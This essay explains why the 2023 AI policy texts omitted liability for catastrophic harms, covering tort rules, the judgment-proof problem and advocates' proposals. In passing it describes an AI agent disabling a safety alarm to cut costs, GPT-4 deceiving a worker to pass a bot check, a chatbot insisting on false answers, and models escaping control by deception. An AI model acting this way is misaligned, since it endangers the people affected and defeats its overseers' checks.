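# Why liability for catastrophic AI harms was missing from the AI policies of 2023

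## What does liability law do, and why does catastrophe strain it?

Liability for AI harm is the legal duty of the people or companies behind an AI system to pay those it injures. The rules come mostly from general accident law, though a legislature can write special ones for AI. In 2023 governments adopted many measures on the most capable AI systems, while researchers and company heads were warning that such systems might one day kill very large numbers of people. The measures relied on testing, reporting and voluntary commitments. A duty to pay for a catastrophe played almost no part in them, although advocates, advisers to US senators and European drafters had all proposed some form of liability. The reasons are partly political and partly legal, because ordinary accident law works badly for the largest harms.

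### How a tort claim works

In English-speaking countries, the law of accidents is part of tort law, which lets people who have been wrongfully harmed sue whoever is responsible, usually for money. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a US law professor and prominent advocate of liability for AI catastrophes, roughly defines a tort as any civil wrong that is not a breach of contract. Car crashes, punches and medical malpractice all qualify.

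A hypothetical accident illustrates the parts of a liability claim. A town's water company buys an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own) to run its treatment works. The agent runs on a model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The water company tells the agent to spend less on chemicals. The agent cuts the disinfectant below the safe level and switches off the alarm that would have warned staff, and 200 residents fall ill. One of them sues the developer. She has never used the agent and has no contract with the developer.

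In an ordinary claim she must establish four things. The developer must have owed her a *duty* to take care, which is a question for the judge. It must have *breached* that duty, which in a US trial is normally a question for the jury. The breach must have *caused* her illness, so she must show that she would have stayed well if the developer had taken more care, not just that the model made her ill. And she must have suffered *damage* of a kind that counts. Bodily illness counts, but purely financial loss and distress count only in narrow circumstances.

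If she succeeds, the jury awards compensatory damages for her actual loss, which covers wages, medical bills and pain, though pain is hard to value precisely. The jury can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but current US law allows them only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. If the water company is also at fault, many US states apply joint and several liability, which lets her recover the whole sum from either company and leaves the companies to settle their shares between themselves.

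### One accident under three rules

If she sues for negligence, she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. She might show that other developers check whether their agents disable alarms that get in the way of a cost target, and that this one did not. If the developer ran every test usual in the industry, she will probably lose, even though the water made her just as ill.

Under product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer behaved carelessly, at least in theory. She has to show that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one particular item, such as a cracked bottle, so the concept hardly fits a model whose copies are all identical. She would have a stronger claim that the design was defective. Some courts compare a product with what consumers legitimately expect of it, and consumers do not expect a water controller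 to silence its own alarm. Other courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test that is very similar to negligence, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. She would also have to establish that a model is a product at all. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one, in a suit against Character Technologies, but US law on software in general is unsettled. And because the rules cover commercial sale and distribution, they may not apply to a stolen model or one that its developer uses only internally.

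The resident's easiest route would be strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when done carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands belongs in the same category. If a judge agreed, the developer's safety tests would be no defence. The resident would have to show only that the model made her ill, and that her illness resulted from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous.

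A judge probably would not agree. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and that under one influential statement of the law, the rule cannot cover an activity in common usage. The comparison with tigers therefore weakens as more companies train such models. Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about which rule is best, but both say that negligence is the only one that clearly applies to AI developers now.

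### Why a duty to pay should prevent harm

One purpose of liability is compensation, but the economic case for it rests on prevention. The price agreed by the developer and the water company leaves out the residents' risk of illness, a cost that economists call an externality. If the developer expects to pay for the illness, it has to count that cost as its own. Suppose an untested agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million of illness. The developer's expected bill is $500,000, so a $200,000 test that removes the danger is worth buying.

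This works even if no regulator knows about the test. Weil stresses this because the companies have the expertise and, as he told Filan, even they do not yet know how to build safe systems. Regulations can only require precautions that somebody has already thought of, but a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to look for new ones, or to wait six months until better tools exist.

Ramakrishnan objects that developers earn nothing for much of the good their models do, such as helping doctors with diagnoses or answering questions about safe doses of a medicine. If developers had to pay for every harm, even when they had been careful, he argues, they would make their models decline questions too often. Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidised developer would still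 save money each time its model declined a risky question. For everyday harms, this seems to me the strongest part of Ramakrishnan's case.

### When the harm exceeds what anyone can pay

In a catastrophic case, again with invented figures, a developer has $10 billion of assets and a new model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. At the value of about $10 million per life that Filan attributes to US regulators, that harm is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The expected harm is $100 million. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is a ten-thousandth of $10 billion, or $1 million. Other people bear the remaining 99 per cent of the risk. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would decline it because it would save only $500,000.

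Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, derived the general form of this result. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay what it would owe. In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p* of an accident with a loss of *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *pL*. But an injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and who weighs only expected costs, minimises *x* + *py*, which does not depend on the size of the loss. A developer with assets below $1 trillion would therefore take the same care whether the potential loss was $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

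The injurer therefore takes too little care. It also takes up activities that it should have left alone, because it goes ahead whenever its own benefit exceeds *x* + *py*. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* traces the early analyses of the problem to three works published between 1983 and 1986, of which Shavell's was the last, so the idea was about forty years old by 2023.

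The gap is smaller for a richer developer. In the example above, a developer with $500 billion of assets would expect to pay $50 million, half of the expected harm. But much of a technology company's value rests on investors' expectations of future profits, and such a disaster would probably destroy most of that value before any claimant could collect.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful injurer pays nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. Ramakrishnan uses this finding to argue against strict liability for AI. In his example, a developer with $5 billion of assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and probabilities below are his, and the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

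| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm ($ million) | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society should want the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic one. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer adopts it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. Ramakrishnan is right about that case. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence raises the amount that a judgment-proof developer will spend on safety, but the developer's assets still limit that amount.

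In the worst catastrophes, even the expected payment of $1 million disappears. Weil observes that nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser disaster might still leave no working courts. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who escape suit. Extinction falls in the second category because the claimants and the defendant are all dead, so the developer's wealth makes no difference. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them some reason to take care. Weil replies, in the interview with Filan, that they would not feel the loss of their own lives as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people.

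Weil calls such risks uninsurable, meaning the harm would be so large that nobody could in practice pay a court award for it. His main remedy is to charge developers punitive damages after near misses, which are events whose harm is small enough to compensate but that could easily have become catastrophes. Compulsory insurance, a legal duty to hold liability cover before doing an activity, would directly address the shortage of assets to pay awards.

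### Standards, foresight and criminals

Even a developer with unlimited money might escape a negligence claim. Reasonable care is much harder to describe for a company that trains frontier models than for a driver, because the methods change from year to year. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project on principles of civil liability for AI only in October 2024. Outsiders also struggle to find out what a developer did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures at many AI laboratories makes it hard to establish liability after harm.

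Weil sees a deeper problem. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks a court would likewise examine how a developer tested its model, not the decision to release a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and a judge's remark in a 1951 English case that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. The precedents support Ramakrishnan on the principle. How courts would apply it to a frontier model is less certain, because the AI developers in the suits he examined had defended themselves by pointing to their precautions, not by claiming that the harm was impossible to prevent.

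Foreseeability is another obstacle, because negligence covers only risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot list all the ways it might cause harm, and a catastrophe may have no precedent. But in 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which would make it harder for them to tell a jury that they had not foreseen the general danger.

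In another version of the waterworks story, a blackmailer uses the model to break into the control system. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation between a careless act and the injury, unless guarding against that crime was part of the care required. They have also ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold driving licences. It is unclear how far this reasoning protects AI developers. Ramakrishnan rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should bear no liability for misuse, but he accepts that courts may need to limit that liability. Proof is even harder if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the blackmailer can then run a private copy and leave no record with the developer.

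### Policy windows

Judges can remove some of these obstacles, but only case by case and after someone has suffered harm, whereas a legislature can act beforehand. The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of when legislatures do so in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials become convinced that something needs attention because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists propose ideas, revise them and discard most of them; those that remain tend to be technically workable, acceptable to other specialists and tolerable to politicians and the public. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three come together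 and a policy window opens, a short period in which an issue has political attention and prepared proposals can pass. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use this period to attach their favoured solution to a current problem. Officials rarely wait for an unfinished proposal, and even a finished one can fail if the politicians in office do not want it.

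## What did the measures governments adopted in 2023 say about liability?

Governments issued or agreed on seven notable texts on advanced AI in 2023. The British government published a white paper in March. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies, and in August China's interim measures on generative AI took effect. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, the same day the G7 governments released a code of conduct. The Bletchley Declaration followed later that week, and in December European negotiators reached a political agreement on the EU AI Act.

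Liability was missing from all seven texts in the sense that none made a new rule about who pays for harm, although China's needs a closer look. Four of them also did not mention the subject. But none of the seven set aside existing accident law, so someone could still have had to pay.

### Promises and declarations

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The first was to have staff and outsiders attack new models in search of flaws (red-teaming). The testers would check whether a model could help people make weapons or break into computers, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward people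 who reported weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish the limits of major new models. The last two commitments were to research bias and privacy and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The full text of the companies' voluntary commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), does not contain the words "liability", "liable", "damages", "compensation" or "insurance". No statute backed the commitments, and the administration called them only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies meant to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies signed up in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

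The resident who fell ill in the waterworks example could not have sued to enforce a promise made to the President. At most, she could have shown the promise to the jury as evidence of what a careful developer does. Even that would have been harder if the water company was using a 2023 model, because the commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released.

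None of the eight voluntary commitments concerned a company's ability to pay. Frontier developers could have promised to carry a stated amount of insurance against accidents. Microsoft made a comparable promise in September 2023, when it said it would pay copyright judgments against business customers over the output of its AI assistants.

The G7 code repeated much of the American list. Its text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, sets out eleven actions for developers, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it as voluntary guidance. The seven governments were more open than the White House about the possible scale of harm, and asked developers to consider the risk that one event might set off a chain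 reaction affecting a whole city. But they wanted developers to respond by testing, documenting and reducing the risk, and they used "accountability" to mean transparency reports, internal policies and monitoring. None of the five words occurs in the code. Its last line, in an action about training data, tells organisations to comply with applicable legal frameworks.

At Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They meant a responsibility to prevent harm rather than to answer for it afterwards, since they went on to mention safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures".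 They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries. The declaration was not binding, and it contains none of the five words either.

### Executive Order 14110

Among the seven measures, Biden's order was the only American one that imposed duties on developers. Most of the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, consists of tasks for federal agencies. Section 4.2 is the main part that applied to companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute about supplies for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples included models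 that could help amateurs make biological weapons and models that could escape human control through deception.

Companies had to report on three matters:

- their training of such models, under way or planned, and the security measures around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

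Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Such a cluster would take about twelve days at full speed to reach the main threshold for models, and longer in practice. Probably no model released by October 2023 had used that much computation, so section 4.2, like the July commitments, was mostly about future models.

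Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information but left decisions about safety to them. Until the federal standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. The section did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. The reports went to the government, so an injured person would still have faced the secrecy that Kierans and colleagues describe.

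AGORA's archive copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), does not contain the words "liability", "liable" or "damages". It uses "compensation" only to mean workers' pay, and "insurance" only in a passage on unemployment benefits. It comes closest to redress in a passage on federal agencies' own use of AI, where Biden wanted minimum practices that could include remedies for people harmed by an automated decision.

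Biden also commissioned studies of AI's effects on the labour market, criminal justice, biosecurity and copyright, and a public consultation on models with published weights. None was specifically about who should pay for an accident. He could hardly have created a general right to sue by executive order, but he could have asked the Justice Department for a report on liability.

Biden's order does mention existing law in section 2(e), one of eight principles he set for federal agencies. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he declares that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations" and promises to enforce existing consumer protection laws. This principle concerns harms to consumers, such as fraud, bias, invasions of privacy and mistakes in fields like healthcare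 and lending. Other parts of the order address biological weapons and loss of human control, for which Biden's remedies are testing, reporting and security.

Section 13(c), standard closing language in executive orders, prevents the order from creating any new right that a private person could enforce in court. It does not affect ordinary tort claims. The resident could not have sued a developer for failing to file a report with the Commerce Department, but she could still have sued it for negligence.

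President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duties but did not affect negligence claims against developers.

### Was China an exception?

China's measures are the best candidate for a liability rule among the texts of 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central bodies issued the binding measures on 10 July. Under Article 9, the provider of a generative AI service bears responsibility as the "producer" of online content, so it cannot present itself as only a channel for the words its model generates.

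The English translation by China Law Translate, which AGORA reproduces as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), contains none of the five words. A word search is weaker evidence here than for the American texts, because the Chinese word *zeren* can mean either "responsibility" or "liability". The translator chose "responsibility" in Article 9 and in the heading of the chapter on enforcement. The consequence attached to the word therefore matters more than how it is translated.

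That consequence is mainly administrative. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in other statutes, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also refer crimes for prosecution. Users can complain to the provider or the authorities, but no article gives an injured person a new claim for damages. The regulators also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) that was in the April 2023 draft, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

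The measures are also poorly suited to catastrophes. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use, so they would not cover an accident during a developer's own experiments. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes their main concern as the safety and security of information content. Article 4 forbids material that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, along with discrimination and false information. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment, but the measures do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

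A Chinese court later drew on the measures to decide whether a chatbot's provider owed a user compensation. In 2025, a man asked the chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explains that the court did not apply the strict rules for defective products because the measures call generative AI a "service". The court instead applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code. Under that rule, Sixth Tone reported, a user must show both fault and actual harm.

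The judges then asked whether the company had been careful enough. They counted in its favour that it had warned users that answers might be wrong, applied the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, and completed the security filings that the state requires. These precautions would have been no defence if Article 9 made providers pay for whatever their models produce. On this reading, China's measures create duties to regulators and help to define reasonable care, but do not make a new rule about who pays. The judges also indicated that they would demand more care in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. The evidence is limited, since this was a small claim before a trial court that has not published its full judgment, and the plaintiff had suffered no real loss.

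### Britain and the European Union

The British and European texts mention liability. *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, the March 2023 white paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, including safety, accountability and redress, but imposed no new duties on developers. The department considered how to divide legal responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system, and concluded that it was too soon to decide on liability because the issue was complex and changing quickly. Of the seven texts, only this one shows a government openly raising the question of new liability rules and postponing it.

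The EU AI Act was the most demanding of the seven measures, although the political agreement reached in December 2023 was not binding until legislators adopted the final text in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Regulators can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

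Unlike damages, fines go to public authorities, so they don't compensate victims. But a regulator can impose a fine for a missed safety test before anyone is hurt, whereas a court awards damages only after an injury. A regulator can therefore penalize a developer for a failure that might lead to a disaster no court would survive. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is small compared with the harm from such a disaster.

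The European legislators left compensation largely to other laws. They stated in the AI Act's preamble that people keep their existing rights to compensation, including those under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. They also provided that companies testing AI in supervised trials remain liable under existing law for damage to third parties. The Act covers liability only briefly because the European Commission had put new liability rules into separate proposals in 2022.

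| Text | What it asked of developers | Binding on developers? | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper, March | Principles for existing regulators to apply | No | Raises liability and postpones a decision |
| White House commitments, July | Testing, security, labelling, public reports | No | No mention |
| China's interim measures, August | Lawful content, data protection, security assessments | Yes, for public services | Provider responsible for content; no new claim for damages |
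| Executive Order 14110, October | Reports on training, weights, tests and clusters | Yes, until January 2025 | No mention; affirms existing legal obligations |
| G7 code, October | Eleven actions on testing, security and transparency | No | No mention; asks for compliance with existing law |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Safety testing and transparency | No | No mention |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December | Bans, risk controls, model evaluations, incident reports | Yes, after adoption in 2024 | Preserves existing claims; creates no new right to damages |

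### Existing law still applied

A developer that injured someone in 2023 could already face a lawsuit, even if its government's declarations and orders left out liability. The Florida case against Character Technologies rested on ordinary tort law, and neither the July commitments nor Executive Order 14110 gave the company immunity. Chinese courts have also ordered AI companies to pay damages. One platform let users upload pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman and train models to produce lookalikes. The platform argued that it merely hosted other people's models and material, but the trial court found that it had contributed to copyright infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) in damages and costs, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

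These sums are a poor guide to a catastrophe, but they show that developers were already subject to liability law. The gap was in how that law handled extreme harm. Under the rules that existed in 2023, a court could order a developer to pay for 200 cases of illness, but the developer did not have to hold enough money to cover a trillion-dollar disaster. None of the seven texts added such a requirement.

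A measure can still affect lawsuits without mentioning them. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expects Chinese courts to increasingly judge providers by the standards in the interim measures. An American jury might likewise treat NIST's guidance on red-teaming, or the promises of July 2023, as evidence of reasonable care. This could help a claimant suing a developer that had skipped the recommended tests, but it could also protect a developer that had run every test and released a dangerous model anyway, as the security filings helped the company in Hangzhou.

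New rights to compensation generally require legislation, or judges willing to extend the law case by case. Four of the seven texts were non-binding: the white paper, the July commitments, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration. China's measures and Biden's order came from executive authorities. Only the AI Act came from a legislature with the power to create new claims for damages.

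## Who proposed liability in 2023, and how far did the proposals get?

People outside government began asking American legislators to create new legal claims against AI developers in the spring of 2023, before most of the seven texts existed. Advocates and researchers published at least four recommendations that year, two senators included liability in an outline for a federal law, and a lawyer presented a detailed scheme to a Senate working group. Some of these proposals included a legal standard and a list of harms, while others contained little more than a call for developers to be liable.

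### The advocates

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the riskiest AI experiments. Three weeks later it published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which makes seven recommendations for what governments should do during the pause. The fourth recommendation concerns liability.

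The institute thought AI makes it unusually hard to say who is at fault for an accident. Developers do not fully understand their own systems, which can change after sale and be used in ways nobody planned. It mentioned new plug-ins that let ChatGPT order food and book travel, and a case where GPT-4 deceived a freelance worker into helping it pass a website's bot check.

The institute wanted developers, at a minimum, to be strictly liable for harm from general-purpose systems, and from systems likely to perform functions that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. A developer and the business that deployed its system would be jointly and severally liable if the developer had authorised the deployment, even implicitly. Under these rules, the resident in the waterworks case would not have had to prove carelessness or a defect, and she could have collected the whole sum from the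 developer, because it had supplied the model to the water company.

That proposal is definite, but it is only three sentences long and would have left most of the details to legislators. The institute wanted developers to pay for harm to communities and society as well as to individuals and property. It did not explain who could sue on society's behalf or how a court would value the damage. It also did not discuss insurance, limits on damages, or what should happen when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Its reasoning did not quite match its recommendation of strict liability, because it wanted to impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence.

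Other parts of the brief drew on more developed work. The Future of Life Institute adopted a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek for its proposed national AI agencies, and cited a detailed technical scheme by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for monitoring computing power. The three footnotes to the liability section cited an article in *Wired* and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, and defined a term, but none referred to legal scholarship.

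In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended liability but had no statutory text for a legislator to introduce. Its model state bill from July 2026 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so a judge would not have to decide whether it is one (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm and lets a developer that has paid recover part of the money from other responsible developers, according to how much each contributed to the harm.

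Five days after the institute's brief, on 17 April, Luke Muehlhauser posted twelve ideas for US policy. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but he was giving his own opinions. One idea was to clarify developers' liability for concrete harms, especially clear physical or financial ones, including those caused by negligent security. He wanted any new liability framework to deal in particular with frontier models that carry out actions. He did not choose between negligence and strict liability.

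Muehlhauser warned that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny and that many things could make them do more harm than good. As far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun to draft details for most of them. So in April 2023 a well-informed funder considered liability unfinished, but he thought the same of the other eleven ideas, and some of those made progress anyway. He had proposed licences for large computing clusters and for frontier models, along with compulsory standards for security and testing. Six months later, Biden's order required companies to report on all four subjects. Reporting was much weaker than what Muehlhauser wanted, but liability did not get even a weak measure. This may be partly because Biden could order reports without new legislation.

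Neither Muehlhauser nor the institute addressed harms too large for anyone to pay for, although the economist Robin Hanson proposed a scheme for such harms the same year. Muehlhauser did want companies to report near misses as well as accidents, to help regulators see where the dangers lay. These reports would also give courts evidence about near misses.

In June the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement that the heads of leading laboratories had signed, described three policies in a one-page document, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. Legal liability came first, followed by closer regulatory scrutiny and human oversight. The Center took its argument for liability from the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its work on the present social effects of AI. AI Now objected that developers of general-purpose systems could use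 a standard disclaimer to shift all responsibility onto the businesses that build on their models, which often lack the resources and access to reduce the risks.

A disclaimer in the contract with the water company would not normally bind the resident, who had signed nothing, but it could prevent the water company from recovering its own losses from the developer. A rule against such disclaimers would preserve some claims, but it would not make the resident's claim easier to prove or increase the developer's assets.

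The centre was trying to build a coalition. It noted that people worried about future catastrophes and people worried about unfair algorithms wanted many of the same regulations, and it hoped that better liability rules could redress misinformation and bias while giving companies a reason to put safety first. It did not name a standard of liability. This was probably convenient for a coalition, since groups that agree on making developers responsible can easily disagree about strict liability, but it gave legislators very little detail to turn into law.

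By autumn, some of the most eminent people in the field had endorsed the general idea of liability. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), released a week before the Bletchley summit, described the dangers of advanced AI and proposed a programme for governments. Its 24 authors included two of the founders of modern machine learning and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Reuters reported that they wanted governments to make companies legally liable for harms (Mukherjee, 2023, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*).

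The paper's only sentence on the subject is more cautious than that. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to hold frontier developers and owners legally accountable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". This qualification is close to a negligence standard, and it may exclude the disasters they feared most. They also wrote that AI systems develop unforeseen abilities, that nobody knows how to align them reliably with complex values, and that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous systems safe. A developer could quote this in court to argue that it could not have prevented the harm. A claimant would answer that the same paper had made the general danger foreseeable, and that the developer could have prevented the harm by not building the model. The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan suggests that it is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

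"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also left unclear whether developers should pay damages to victims or penalties to a regulator. It was more exact in asking companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and in asking governments to require the registration of models, protect whistleblowers and prepare to license exceptionally capable systems. The paper did use the economic argument behind liability when it compared AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers and leave society to deal with the consequences, but its main remedy was safety standards enforced by national institutions. The governments that met at Bletchley a week later did not take up the idea of liability.

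### Into the federal government

The day after the Future of Life Institute published its brief, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a consultation on the closely related subject of AI accountability. NTIA is part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) invited views on measures to make AI systems accountable, including regulation and self-regulation.

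According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, the agency asked 34 questions and mainly sought ideas about audits, assessments and certifications, which would let a company show that its system deserved trust. The agency also thought that companies should face consequences when their systems were not trustworthy. Accountability could have meant a duty to pay for accidents, but the consultation focused on audits, so the responses were likely to do the same.

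NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024, nearly a year after the consultation began. In its chapter on liability, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the agency noted that much work was under way to understand how existing law applied to AI. According to NTIA's announcement of the report, it advised the federal government to work with interested parties on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to AI, including who answers for harm, and for supplementing those rules. The agency expected courts to clarify the legal standards gradually, according to Hogan Lovells' summary, *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*.

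In Congress, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and in September 2023 released a one-page outline for a federal AI statute, archived as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The senators wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

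The senators also wanted Congress to create private rights of action, which would let individuals sue AI companies under a statute without waiting for a regulator. These would apply where AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights "or otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms a court can recognise, which would presumably include physical injury. The senators also wanted Congress to state that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. They had already introduced a separate bill on that point in June.

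For the resident, these provisions would have changed little by themselves. She could already sue for negligence, and the senators did not say the new statute would require her to prove less. Section 230 would not have been much of an obstacle either, because it concerns published content. It matters more when a chatbot tells someone how to make a poison than when an agent switches off an alarm. The senators' examples were deepfake pornography, child sexual abuse material and election interference, and they asked Congress to prohibit these directly.

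The licensing scheme had more potential to address catastrophes, because a regulator can make insurance or a minimum amount of capital a condition of a licence and check for both before anyone trains a model. The senators listed neither among their conditions. Still, their proposal had the strongest political backing of any in 2023, since it came from both parties and from legislators responsible for the subject. It remained an outline, and AGORA's copy, collected a year after the senators released it, still lists it as a proposal that Congress has not enacted.

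### The Senate forum of 8 November

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a parallel effort with three colleagues from both parties. In the autumn of 2023 they held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which senators questioned invited experts. The sixth, on 8 November, covered privacy and liability. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) allotted an hour to each. He spoke almost entirely about personal data and emotional manipulation, then introduced the liability hour as a discussion of what to do when AI companies violate people's trust.

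The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the report that the senators issued the following spring, lists sixteen participants. If all spoke about liability, each had less than four minutes. They included the president of the trial lawyers' association, the head of a consumer electronics trade body and the chief executive of Match Group, which owns dating apps. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

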